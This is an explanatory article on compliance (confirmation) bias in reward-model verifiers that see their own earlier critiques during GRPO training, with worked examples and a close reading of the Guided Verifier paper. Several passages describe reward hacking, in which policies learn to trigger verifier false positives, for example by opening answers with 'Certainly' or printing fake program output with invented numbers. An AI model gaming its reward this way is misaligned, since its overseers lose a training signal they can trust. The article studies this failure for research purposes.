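# Confirmation bias in reward models that see their own earlier feedback

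## What does it mean for a reward model to see its own earlier feedback?

A reward model scores another model's outputs during training, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Some reward models also write comments on the outputs they score. The model being trained receives these comments while it is still working on the problem, then submits another attempt to the same reward model. Designers have to decide whether to include the earlier comments in the reward model's input when it scores the new attempt. If they do, the reward model may give the attempt a high score for following the comments, even where the comments were wrong.

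### How scores change a model

The model being trained is called the *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to get more of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the answer. The same policy can give different answers to the same prompt, and training changes how likely each answer is.

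Each update multiplies a direction by a number. The direction is the change in the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that would make a particular answer more probable. The number represents how good that answer was. A positive number makes the answer more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. Most current methods use the *advantage*, which measures how much better an answer is than the average answer. The update doesn't account for why a score was high, so it reinforces an answer that got its score by mistake as much as one that deserved the same score.

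Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method of this kind, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It estimates the average by sampling. The policy answers the same question several times, the reward model scores every answer, and each answer's advantage is its own score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

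Here rᵢ is the score of answer i and G is the number of answers in the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, but this example uses four to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose answers 1 and 2 are right and answers 3 and 4 are wrong. The table gives the advantages when the reward model scores all four correctly and when it wrongly accepts answer 3.

| Answer | Score, no errors | Advantage | Score, answer 3 wrongly accepted | Advantage |
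|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 (right) | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.73 |

With no errors the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. With the error they are 0.75 and about 0.43. One bad score has turned a push against answer 3 into a push towards it, and the two right answers have lost about two fifths of their own push. (Conventions for the standard deviation differ, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The table divides by G; dividing by G − 1 would shrink the advantages and leave their signs alone. Lambert also describes a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that skips the division altogether, and the signs survive that too.)

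Some errors are harmless here. If a reward model adds the same bonus to every answer in the group, the mean rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) similarly argues that GRPO can work with an imperfect reward model as long as the model ranks the answers correctly. The error in the table breaks the ranking because it gives a wrong answer the same score as the right ones.

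### Scores, critiques and steps

A *verifier* is a reward model that checks a step or an answer. It may also write a *critique*, which is feedback to the policy, including any instruction on what to do next. Some papers call a critique "guidance". *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts verifiers by the form of their output, which can be a yes or no, a score, a ranking or a text. Text carries the most information. If the policy misreads one bar in a chart, a critique can identify the bar, but a score of 0 can't.

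Scores and critiques also act on different timescales. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) distinguishes written feedback that redirects a single attempt from feedback that alters the weights. A comment that step 3 contains an error, and that the policy should divide by 2 instead of 4, changes only the rest of that attempt. A judgement that one response is better than another affects everything the model does after training on it. When a verifier both critiques and scores, its critique shapes the policy's next step, and its score for that step changes the policy's weights. The effect of a mistaken critique can therefore end with the current attempt, unless the score that follows rewards the policy for acting on it.

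Verifiers also differ in when they score. An outcome score comes once, at the end of the answer, while a process reward model scores each step, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert points out that these labels apply to the step itself and do not necessarily show whether the whole attempt is on the right path.

*DeepSeekMath* compared step scores with a single final score in GRPO and got better results from step scores. With a single final score, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer receives the same advantage. With step scores, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones, so a late score also affects earlier steps. If the verifier wrongly approves step 3, the tokens in steps 1 and 2 also get credit, including any that contained the original mistake.

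### What goes into the context

A reward model "sees" its earlier feedback when that feedback is in its *context*, the text and images it receives as input. Apart from chance in the sampling, a language model's output depends only on its context and its weights. A verifier's weights normally stay fixed while it scores a batch of work, though they may change over a longer run. In one version of its method, *DeepSeekMath* retrained the reward model between rounds on fresh outputs from the policy. Within a single problem, then, the verifier's earlier judgements can affect later ones only through the context. When it scores step 2, it has no record of its critique of step 1 unless the system includes that critique in the input.

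Both designs arise naturally. Guan and colleagues describe the usual input to a verifier as the user's query followed by the model's output, which does not include earlier critiques. But a developer might run the policy and the verifier as two participants in a conversation, and chat software usually supplies the whole transcript at every turn. The verifier then sees its earlier critiques unless the developer removes them.

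### A three-turn example

For example, a bar chart shows that a bakery sold 30 loaves on Monday and 90 on Tuesday. The question is how many more loaves it sold on Tuesday, and the right answer is 60.

In the first turn, the policy misreads the chart and writes that Monday's bar stands at 40. In the second turn, the verifier correctly marks this step as wrong, but its critique misreads the bar as 20 and tells the policy to subtract 20 from 90. In the third turn, the policy follows the critique and writes that Monday's bar stands at 20 and that the difference is 70. The verifier must now score this new step, which is wrong and should get 0.

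Write v for the chart, q for the question, o₁ and o₂ for the policy's two steps, and g₁ for the critique. The verifier could make its last judgement from either of these contexts:

- with the earlier critique: v, q, o₁, g₁, o₂
- without it: v, q, o₁, o₂

The version without the critique is a *clean context*, which leaves out the verifier's own earlier critiques and scores. Both versions include the chart, which is the *evidence* the verifier should judge the step against. The fuller context adds a second standard of comparison, the critique g₁. The policy did everything g₁ asked, so o₂ is perfect by that standard but wrong according to the chart.

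A *false approval*, a wrong output that the verifier accepts as right, can happen with or without the critique in view. A verifier that misread the bar as 20 once may well misread it as 20 again, so a false approval when the critique is present does not by itself show that the critique caused it. To test for that, an experimenter would have to score many such steps in both contexts and compare how often the verifier accepts the wrong ones.

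### Confirmation bias, in people and in models

The suspected problem is usually called confirmation bias, a term from psychology. In the review *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) uses it for a tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes or expects, or a hypothesis they are testing. People usually do this unwittingly, and they can do it even when they have nothing at stake. In an experiment that Peter Wason devised in 1960, participants had to discover the rule behind triplets of numbers such as 2-4-6. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then tested only triplets that fitted the guess. Each test got a yes, but would have got one even if the real rule had been any three increasing numbers, so participants could keep getting yeses without learning that they were wrong.

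Nickerson also explains when an observation counts as evidence for a hypothesis. It depends on the ratio of the observation's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. When that ratio is close to 1, the observation is almost no evidence for the hypothesis, however well the two agree. In the bakery example, the critique contained the figure 20 for Monday's bar, and a policy that reliably follows instructions would have written that figure whether or not it was correct. The match between critique and step therefore looks like confirmation but provides hardly any information about the chart.

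Researchers who say a verifier has confirmation bias need not suppose that it holds beliefs or wants to defend them. They mean that when the earlier critique is in the context, the verifier scores a step higher for having followed it, whether or not the evidence supports the step. A more exact name for this is *compliance bias*. It is closest to the form of confirmation bias that Nickerson calls unmotivated, and it covers only the interpreting half of the definition, since a verifier like the one in the example works with the evidence in its context and does not look for more. Unlike a juror's first impression of a case, the critique is also something a developer can easily delete.

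A *hallucination* is an output containing a claim that the evidence does not support, such as a statement that a bar is at 20 when the chart shows it at 30. Some researchers also count faulty reasoning steps as hallucinations. An *echo chamber* ordinarily means a group whose members keep hearing their own opinions repeated. Here it means that the policy repeats a verifier's statement back to the verifier, which then treats the repetition as independent support. By the third turn of the bakery example, the fuller context contains the figure 20 from both the verifier and the policy, but both come from the same misreading.

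As a remedy, *Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed showing the critiques to the policy but keeping them out of the verifier's context. Whether this helps overall depends on how often verifiers actually reward obedience to their critiques over evidence, how many of their false approvals have other causes that a clean context would not fix, and how much worse a verifier judges without a record of what it asked for.

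## Why might a verifier reward obedience instead of evidence?

Sun and colleagues hide the critiques because they suspect that a verifier might otherwise show compliance bias. Calling this a bias assumes that a verifier's old critiques shouldn't affect the score at all.

### What an ideal verifier would ignore

Write zₜ for the validity of step oₜ, with 1 for valid and 0 for invalid. In the bakery example, the validity of "Monday's bar stands at 20" depends on the chart v, the question q and the steps so far. Nothing the verifier has written can move the bar. The verifier also produced its critique from the same chart, the same question and the steps up to that point, plus some chance in the sampling. Someone who already has all of these therefore learns nothing about the step's validity from the critiques:

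P(zₜ = 1 | v, q, o₁, …, oₜ, g₁, …, gₜ₋₁) = P(zₜ = 1 | v, q, o₁, …, oₜ)

The right-hand side is the score an ideal verifier would give, and it contains no critique. With a clear chart, both sides are 0 or 1. The equation also holds if the chart is blurred and the truth uncertain, provided the critiques came from the same blurred chart. The critique g₁ explains why the policy wrote 20, but once the step is in the context, that reason has no bearing on whether the step is true.

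If a developer deletes only the critiques and the verifier's scores change, the cause could be bias, or the verifier could have been reusing earlier computation. Reading a bar off a chart takes work, and a real model may do it well on one turn and badly on the next. If it counted the gridlines carefully when it wrote the critique, the critique preserves the result. An ideal verifier could repeat the count with no extra effort, but a real one may benefit from its notes, and would benefit more from a second reading whose errors were independent of those in the first.

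The equation assumes that the critique came only from material the verifier still has. If the verifier used a calculator, an answer key or a sharper image when it wrote g₁, the critique contains evidence that a clean context lacks. The equation also assumes that the step makes sense by itself. A step such as "Corrected as you suggested" can't be checked without the suggestion. Finally, the equation assumes that the score is meant to measure validity. A designer who wants to train a policy to take instructions could reasonably reward obedience.

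### Counting one reading twice

A real verifier can depart from the ideal by treating its earlier critique as independent evidence. Suppose Monday's bar is at either 20 or 30, both equally likely beforehand, and the verifier reads such bars correctly 80% of the time. A reading of 20 then has odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. On the next turn, the verifier reads the bar as 20 again and also sees 20 in its earlier critique. If the errors in the two readings were independent, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94% confidence.

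But the verifier is the same model looking at the same chart. If its second look repeats any error in the first, it would have produced 20 whether or not 20 was correct, so it adds no evidence and the odds should stay at 4 to 1. A verifier that multiplies the odds by 4 anyway, to 16 to 1, will be 94% confident in readings that are wrong a fifth of the time. Counting the policy's obedient step as a third independent reading would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or 98%.

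Most real cases lie between full independence and exact repetition. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) give a standard formula for normally distributed errors, in which k readings whose errors have correlation ρ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Two readings are worth 2 when ρ is 0, about 1.33 when it is 0.5, and 1 when it is 1. They also built a test with yes-or-no reports where they could calculate the right answer exactly. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports when their errors were independent, 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 when the reports were copies.

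Four current models then received such reports, with and without an instruction to count each source once. The instruction moved Claude Haiku 5.5 closer to the exact answer when the reports from a source were copies, and further away by about the same amount when they were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly when the reports were independent, which made their answers worse. Discarding a report or a critique is right when it repeats earlier evidence but wasteful when it adds new evidence.

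*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studies how a model that already leans towards an answer responds to an answer suggested from outside. A model that followed Bayes' rule would count its own inclination once, then adjust for how reliable the source is and what kinds of error it makes. If the suggestion is the model's own earlier reading of the same chart, the adjustment should be close to zero.

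On arithmetic problems, all nine models tested gave their own prior inclination between 0.20 and 0.65 of its proper weight, which gave the suggestion more influence. Across the wider study, models adopted suggestions more readily when they were already inclined towards them, including wrong answers of the kind they typically gave themselves. A verifier's own misreading is that kind of suggestion. On one set of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggestions they had correctly judged invalid in a separate test, so being able to check an answer didn't always stop them from adopting a wrong one. The results make compliance bias in verifiers plausible but don't measure it, because these models were answering questions rather than scoring another model's steps.

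Compliance bias could also arise without double counting. If a verifier's critiques are usually right, steps that follow them are usually right too. Suppose 90% of critiques are right, the policy follows them faithfully, and the verifier's reading of the chart is 80% reliable. Checking whether a step followed the critique then predicts validity 90% of the time, which is more accurate than reading the chart and takes less work. Training a verifier on such conversations, with the critiques visible, would favour this shortcut. The verifier's average accuracy might even rise, but it would approve nearly every step in the remaining 10%, where the policy had followed a wrong critique. A test that reported only overall accuracy could miss this.

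### Compliance bias and anchoring pull in different directions

"Confirmation bias" can refer to both compliance bias, which depends on how the policy responded to the critique, and *anchoring*, in which an earlier score or verdict pulls a later one towards it. When the verifier rejects a step and the policy revises it as instructed, compliance bias raises the new score while anchoring lowers it.

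A hypothetical example shows why this matters for experiments. Suppose the evidence alone would earn the new step a score of 0.5. Anchoring moves that score a fifth of the way towards the previous score, and compliance bias adds 0.1 if the step followed the verifier's earlier feedback.

| New step | After a rejection (previous score 0) | After an approval (previous score 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the critique | 0.4 | 0.6 |
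| Obeys the critique | 0.5 | 0.7 |

An obedient revision after a rejection scores 0.5, the same as it would with no history. An experimenter who compared only such revisions with and without the history would find no difference and might conclude that the history was harmless. They would have to compare obedient and disobedient steps that follow the same verdict to find the compliance bias, and steps that treat the critique the same way but follow different verdicts to find the anchoring. Real effects needn't cancel exactly, but an average over mixed cases could still hide both.

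The difference also affects the remedy. Deleting the earlier scores but keeping the critiques would not reduce compliance bias. It might not remove anchoring either, because a critique that begins "this step is wrong" still reveals the verdict. A clean context removes both the scores and the critiques.

### How a small bonus becomes a large push

Compliance bias matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation because the score changes the policy. *Guided Verifier* gives a weight of 0.8 to a correct final answer, 0.1 to the verifier's score and 0.1 to correct formatting. With a weight of 0.1, a biased verifier seems at first unable to do much harm.

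For example, a group might contain four correctly formatted attempts at one problem. Attempts 1 and 3 followed the critiques and have a verifier score of 1, while attempts 2 and 4 did not follow them and have a score of 0.5. The table shows what GRPO does if all four final answers are wrong, and if attempts 1 and 2 are right.

| Attempt | Verifier score | Reward, all wrong | Advantage | Reward, 1 and 2 right | Advantage |
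|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (obeyed) | 1 | 0.20 | +1.00 | 1.00 | +1.06 |
| 2 (did not) | 0.5 | 0.15 | −1.00 | 0.95 | +0.94 |
| 3 (obeyed) | 1 | 0.20 | +1.00 | 0.20 | −0.94 |
| 4 (did not) | 0.5 | 0.15 | −1.00 | 0.15 | −1.06 |

In the all-wrong group, the mean reward is 0.175 and the standard deviation is 0.025. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a reward gap of 0.05 into an advantage gap of 2. Cutting the verifier's weight to 0.01 would not help, because the reward gap and the standard deviation would both shrink tenfold. The rewards would become 0.110 and 0.105, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

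When attempts differ in correctness, the weight on correctness gives a right answer at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2, so the verifier can't reverse their order. The standard deviation is about 0.40, and the advantage gap between the two wrong attempts falls from 2 to about 0.12. If every answer in a group is right, correctness is tied, just as it is in the all-wrong group. Training on an all-right group would push the policy away from attempts that reached the right answer without following the critiques.

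Ties in correctness are common on hard problems. If a policy gets a problem right in 20% of independent attempts, 41% of its groups of four will be entirely wrong, and at 5% the figure is 81%. If the attempts in such a group were also formatted equally well, the group would have no effect on the policy without the verifier's score, because every advantage would be zero. Scoring steps is appealing partly because it lets the policy learn from these groups, and an accurate verifier can give credit for partial progress. But it also means that the verifier has the most influence where the policy is weakest and where there are no differences in correctness to offset the verifier's scores.

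In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) proves the general result that when every attempt in a group fails, the weight on an extra reward cancels out of the advantage, provided that differences in that reward are much larger than the group's other reward differences. In the bakery-style example, this condition would fail if one of the four wrong attempts also had bad formatting. That attempt would lose 0.1, twice the gap the verifier created, and the verifier would no longer determine the ranking.

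Wang tested the result on agents learning household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The agents received a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When this reward had a weight of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the advantages reached similar sizes and the agents ended up completing at most 1% of tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to that of agents trained without the extra reward.

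Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found a similar collapse with a penalty on long answers. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, began with about 71.5% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After 40 training steps, accuracy was 5.5% with a penalty weight of 0.1, 8.0% with 0.3 and zero with 0.5. Among wrong answers, the shortest had the highest reward, so the model learned to write almost nothing. With a weight of 0.3, giving no advantage to groups whose answers were all right or all wrong prevented the collapse, and accuracy was 75.4%. Dropping the standard deviation also prevented it.

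These collapses probably overstate what compliance bias would do. Neither experiment used a language model as the verifier. Yu also rewarded longer wrong answers in one run and wrong answers in the expected format in another, and neither run collapsed. Padded or formatted answers still have room for a solution, which very short answers leave out. An obedient policy still writes full solutions, so it seems more like the runs that didn't collapse. Compliance bias seems more likely to push the policy in the wrong direction on hard problems than to cause total collapse, but showing this would take an experiment with an actual biased verifier.

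Other work has found the same amplification with learned reward models. In image generation, these models give similar images nearly identical scores, and normalisation magnifies the differences. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this "illusory advantage". In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division step from normalisation improved both the quality and the variety of a language model's answers when the reward was noisy.

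Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* that if a verifier misjudges a small fraction of a policy's actions, the error in the average update is at most that fraction times a constant. Under the same assumptions, giving the verifier a weight of 0.1 would cut the maximum error tenfold. But the proof covers an update without normalisation, over a fixed set of situations, and GRPO's division removes that protection in tied groups.

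### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Every verifier makes mistakes, but policies can still learn from quite unreliable verifiers. The harm from these mistakes depends heavily on whether the policy can cause them.

The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the *false negative rate* is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Subtracting both from 1 gives a number usually written J:

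J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A verifier's J is the difference between a right answer's chance of approval and a wrong answer's. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, J is 0.7. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives what GRPO does when the verifier's errors are random, meaning they depend only on whether the answer is right. If J is positive, the policy improves, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The paper's experiments on Python programming showed the predicted switch at zero.

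Slower learning can still lead to a lower final score when training stops after a fixed number of steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in the same programming experiments, final scores were 14.6 to 16.0 when J was 0.3, compared with 20.8 with a clean verifier. The score of 14.6 came from the verifier with more false positives.

Compliance bias breaks the assumption of random error, because the chance of a false approval depends on what the policy does. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right steps, 10% of wrong steps that ignored its critique, and 95% of wrong steps that obeyed it. If a tenth of the wrong steps are obedient at the start of training, the overall false positive rate is 18.5% and J is about 0.72. That looks healthy, but a wrong step that obeys is more likely to be approved than a right one. If training makes obedience more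 common, the policy will make more of the errors the verifier is worst at catching, even though the verifier hasn't changed. J falls to about 0.38 when half of the wrong steps are obedient, and to −0.05 when all of them are.

Gupta and Joshi call a false positive *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Obedience seems an easy trigger to find, because the verifier writes the instruction into the policy's context and most language models have already been trained to follow instructions.

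In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier and used it to train two models on arithmetic. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, kept mostly sound reasoning, and stopped improving too early. When it instead accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write imitation program output with made-up numbers. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean verifier.

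Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the trigger appears before training and by its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have if a perfect verifier scored them. A common trigger with a positive conditional advantage tends to produce a plateau, because answers containing it are decent but earn full reward without improving further. When the conditional advantage is negative, a common trigger tends to produce collapse, while a rare one tends to fade.

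For compliance bias, this suggests that the outcome depends on the quality of the critiques. The policy would often obey critiques from the start. If most critiques are right, obedient answers will be better than average, and the likely harm is a plateau where the policy gets full marks from the verifier while its remaining errors go uncorrected. If the verifier is usually wrong about some type of problem, such as charts with an unusual scale, obedience on those problems has a negative conditional advantage, and training could make the policy worse at them. The bias would also have to be fairly strong for the policy to learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiments, the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

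A verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how training will end. In another test, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted wrong answers close to the truth. Narrowing the accepted range to one side of the truth reduced false positives at the start, but training ended worse, especially for one of the two models. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushed the models towards systematic over- or underestimates. A verifier that always misreads bars in the same direction could push a policy in a similar way.

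Access to the right answers offers some protection. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on one training step in ten, the plateaus mostly became delays. Preventing collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the model still produced the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning. A reward that gives 0.8 for the correct final answer applies such a check to every attempt, so a biased verifier can steer training only when a group's attempts are all correct or all incorrect. If the verifier's score is the whole reward, as it may have to be for tasks with no answer key, no group has this check.

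## How does the Guided Verifier system hide past critiques, and did it test the effect?

*Guided Verifier* is a system for training a model to answer questions about images, mostly maths problems with a diagram or a chart. Sun and colleagues released it on 4 February 2026. If a policy works alone and misreads the diagram in its first step, every later step builds on the mistake, and the low score at the end doesn't show where the error occurred. To fix this, they added a verifier that comments after each step, while the policy can still recover. The verifier doesn't see its old comments, a small part of the design that they defend in a short appendix.

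### The three stages of training

The first stage produces training data for the verifier. A simulated teacher and student work through maths problems with images. The student offers one small step at a time, and the teacher corrects it. GPT-4o then judges each student step ten times. A step counts as valid if at least 70% of the judgements are favourable and as hallucinated if at most 30% are. Sun and colleagues discard the steps in between. They keep only dialogues that end with a valid final answer and have no more than 15% hallucinated steps. The dataset, CoRe, has 2,792 dialogues and 26,360 labelled steps.

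About 95% of those steps are valid, so a verifier that approved every step would agree with about 95% of the labels. High accuracy on CoRe would therefore be weak evidence that a verifier catches errors. The filters probably also remove most dialogues in which the student followed a bad correction and never recovered. A verifier would need those dialogues to learn that a step can follow a correction and still be invalid.

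In the second stage, Sun and colleagues fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that takes images and text. It learns to write a critique of a step and then score the step 1 if it is valid or 0 if it is hallucinated. They freeze the image encoder, so this training doesn't change how the verifier encodes images.

In the third stage, they freeze the whole verifier and train the policy, which starts from the same Qwen3-VL model, on a set of geometry problems. They use a version of GRPO they call *Guided-GRPO*, in which the policy makes eight attempts at each problem, with up to ten verifier turns per attempt. As before, the reward gives a weight of 0.8 to a correct final answer and 0.1 each to the verifier's score and the formatting. The verifier's score for an attempt is r_ver = 1 − N_fail / T, the share of its T steps that the verifier did not reject. One rejection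 in two steps gives 0.5, and one rejection in five gives 0.8. A policy can therefore raise r_ver by making fewer errors or by adding easy steps that the verifier is sure to accept.

### What each model has in its context

Two formulas define the conditioning asymmetry. Here P stands for each model's standing instructions, ⊕ for joining pieces of text and images together, and T(g) for a critique placed in a template:

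- policy, before writing step t (equation 7): P_policy ⊕ v ⊕ q ⊕ o₁ … oₜ₋₁ ⊕ T(gₜ₋₁)
- verifier, after step t (equation 8): P_verifier ⊕ v ⊕ q ⊕ o₁ … oₜ

The verifier gets the image, the question and all of the policy's steps, but not its own past critiques, as in the version of the bakery example without the critique. The policy gets only the latest critique, because Sun and colleagues worried that old ones would clutter its context. By the fifth step, the policy no longer has the first three critiques, although its own earlier steps may still repeat parts of them.

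The verifier writes its critique and score in a single reply, with the score on the last line, so the current critique is in its context when it produces the score. Equation 8 leaves out only the critiques from earlier turns.

In Appendix A.3, Sun and colleagues explain that they hide the critique because they worry about compliance bias, which they call confirmation bias and an echo chamber. They write that the policy then optimises for following instructions, while the verifier optimises for agreement with the image. They call this split "orthogonality" and claim that the "causal separation" stops a model from repeatedly reinforcing its own errors.

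Both terms are too strong. The verifier is frozen in the third stage, so it isn't optimising for anything, and most of the policy's reward comes from the final answer, with no term for following instructions. Equation 8 also closes only the direct path from critique to score. The critique still influences the policy's next step, which the verifier reads. The worry is reasonable, but Appendix A.3 offers only an argument for it and no experiment.

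The appendix also defines the verifier's context differently from equation 8. In the appendix's version, the history stops at step t − 1, so the verifier would have to score step t without seeing it. This is almost certainly a mistake, because in every printed example the verifier responds to the step the policy has just written.

### Did the verifier learn with its critiques in view?

A second discrepancy, between the fine-tuning formula and the training data, could matter more. The formula gives the verifier the image, the question and the policy's steps, as equation 8 does. But Sun and colleagues describe the CoRe data as dialogues that alternate between solver and verifier, with about ten solver turns each. If they trained on whole dialogues, the verifier would have seen its first four critiques while learning to write the fifth.

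Some details point that way. Sun and colleagues' statistics describe the 2,792 items used for fine-tuning as multi-turn dialogues, and the maximum training length, 28,699 tokens, is close to the limit of 28,000 they set for a whole dialogue. They fine-tuned with LLaMA Factory, an open-source tool. According to its *Data Preparation* page, the model also learns from the responses in earlier turns when the data is multi-turn. But that remark concerns a different data format from theirs, and they could have split the dialogues into single steps first. The code that builds the training examples would settle the question, and they list a public repository for it.

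If the critiques were visible, the verifier may have learned the shortcut of checking whether a step followed the last critique, since steps that did so in CoRe were probably nearly all valid. In the third stage, it would then have lost access to those critiques and had to judge from a kind of context it had not trained on. Hiding the critiques would block the shortcut but might also make the verifier less accurate for reasons unrelated to bias.

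### Putting a price on missed errors

Theorem 3.1, the main formal result, can be used to estimate how much compliance bias would lower the chance that every step is valid. Let ε be the chance that the policy gets a step wrong, δ the chance that the verifier misses a wrong step, and T the number of steps. The chance that every step is valid is (1 − ε)^T without a verifier and, according to the theorem, (1 − εδ)^T with one.

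Suppose the policy errs on one step in ten and a solution takes ten steps. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which visible critiques raise the miss rate from 0.3 to 0.8. Sun and colleagues report neither rate.

| Arrangement | Miss rate δ | Chains with every step valid |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | – | 35% |
| Verifier with a clean context | 0.3 | 74% |
| Verifier that sees its critiques | 0.8 | 43% |

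The verifier's benefit would shrink from about 39 percentage points to about 9. This estimate is pessimistic because it applies the higher miss rate to every step, while compliance bias can only affect steps that follow a critique.

The theorem also assumes that every detected error gets corrected. In the system, the verifier responds to a detected error with a critique, and the policy's next attempt may also fail. If a detected error leads to a valid step only half the time, the chance of a valid step is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.935, and the chance of ten in a row is 51% instead of 74%. If the miss rate were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the chance of ten in a row would be 39%, compared with 35% without a verifier.

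The assumption better suits the setting described in *VERDICT* (2026), where the verifier either accepts a step or rejects it and has the model sample another. Rejected steps never enter the chain, whereas in *Guided Verifier* they stay in the history and the policy has to write a repair after them. If every resample has the same 10% error rate and the verifier misses 30% of errors, an accepted step is valid with probability 0.9 / 0.93, or about 0.968, which is close to the theorem's 0.97. Compliance bias can't arise in this setting because there is no written critique for the policy to follow, but the policy also gets no advice on what to change.

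False rejections count against the verifier too. If it rejects valid steps at a rate α, Sun and colleagues show that guidance helps only when

ε(1 − δ) > (1 − ε)α

With the figures above, α must stay below 7.8%. If the miss rate rose to 0.8, the limit would drop to 2.2%, because the verifier would catch fewer errors to offset its mistakes. The condition is somewhat strict, since it treats every rejected valid step as lost. In one of the paper's examples, the verifier rejects a correct geometric argument, then makes essentially the same argument in its critique. The policy restates it and the verifier accepts. The rejection added a turn and reduced r_ver, but the answer was still right.

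### What the benchmark scores compare

The headline result is 51.07% on MathVerse, a benchmark of maths problems with diagrams, against 47.77% for plain GRPO on the same base model. Sun and colleagues also tried several combinations of policy and verifier:

| Policy | Verifier at test time | MathVerse accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 46.83 |
| Base model | Not fine-tuned | 45.69 |
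| Base model | Fine-tuned on CoRe | 47.23 |
| Plain GRPO | None | 47.77 |
| Guided-GRPO | Not fine-tuned | 49.62 |
| Guided-GRPO | Fine-tuned on CoRe | 51.07 |

The 3.3-point gap compares two models working together with one working alone. Sun and colleagues describe a test of the Guided-GRPO policy without the verifier, intended to show how much the policy had absorbed, but they report no score for it. The score of 51.07 could therefore reflect a better policy, help from the verifier at test time, or both.

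The verifier sometimes helps the policy a great deal. In one printed problem, the policy must find how far to rotate a line to make it parallel to another. The verifier's instructions forbid it to calculate the final result, but its critique states that the line must turn by 20 degrees. The policy repeats this with a false justification (that 50 degrees is the complement of 70), and the verifier gives the step a 1. The attempt counts as a success because the answer is right, but a policy working alone would have had to find the 20 degrees itself.

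In another appendix, Sun and colleagues argue that the policy will come to need the verifier less as training continues. A rejection lowers the reward, so the policy should provoke one only when the resulting critique makes a right answer more likely. But in a ten-step attempt, one rejection subtracts 0.01 and a right answer adds 0.8, so provoking a rejection raises the expected reward whenever it increases the chance of a right answer by more than 1.25 percentage points. That gives the policy only a weak incentive to rely less on the verifier, except in groups tied on correctness, where GRPO's normalisation magnifies it. Scoring the policy without the verifier would have tested the prediction.

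The Guided Verifier paper also counts it as a benefit that the policy learns to follow instructions. In its analysis, an attempt that starts with an error, follows the verifier's advice and reaches the right answer gets a positive advantage, whereas a policy working alone would usually have failed. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so it reinforces the original error along with the recovery. It also reinforces following the verifier's advice, which is the behaviour that triggers compliance bias.

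Scores on the other benchmarks rose by similar amounts. On MathVista, another visual maths benchmark, the score rose from 73.56 to 77.88 on geometry and from 72.60 to 76.51 on algebra. On MMMU, which covers a wider range of subjects, it rose from 67.33 to 72.11. Comparisons with scores published elsewhere are less reliable. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports 75.9 to 77.7 for a Gemini Flash model on MathVerse, whereas Sun and colleagues measured 50.76 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, so the test set-up evidently makes a large difference. Sun and colleagues also report two different scores for the same system on the text-only component of MathVerse, 53.43 in one table and 50.51 in three others.

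These comparisons can show that guidance helped, but they don't isolate the effect of hiding past critiques, because Sun and colleagues describe every guided run as using the clean context of equation 8.

### A better solver was not a better verifier

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a policy makes a better verifier as it gets better at solving problems. They saved copies of the policy during training and used each as the verifier for the final policy.

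| Verifier | MathVerse (%) | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at step 0 | 49.62 | 69.56 |
| Policy at step 60 | 46.93 | 66.11 |
| Policy at step 120 | 49.52 | 68.89 |
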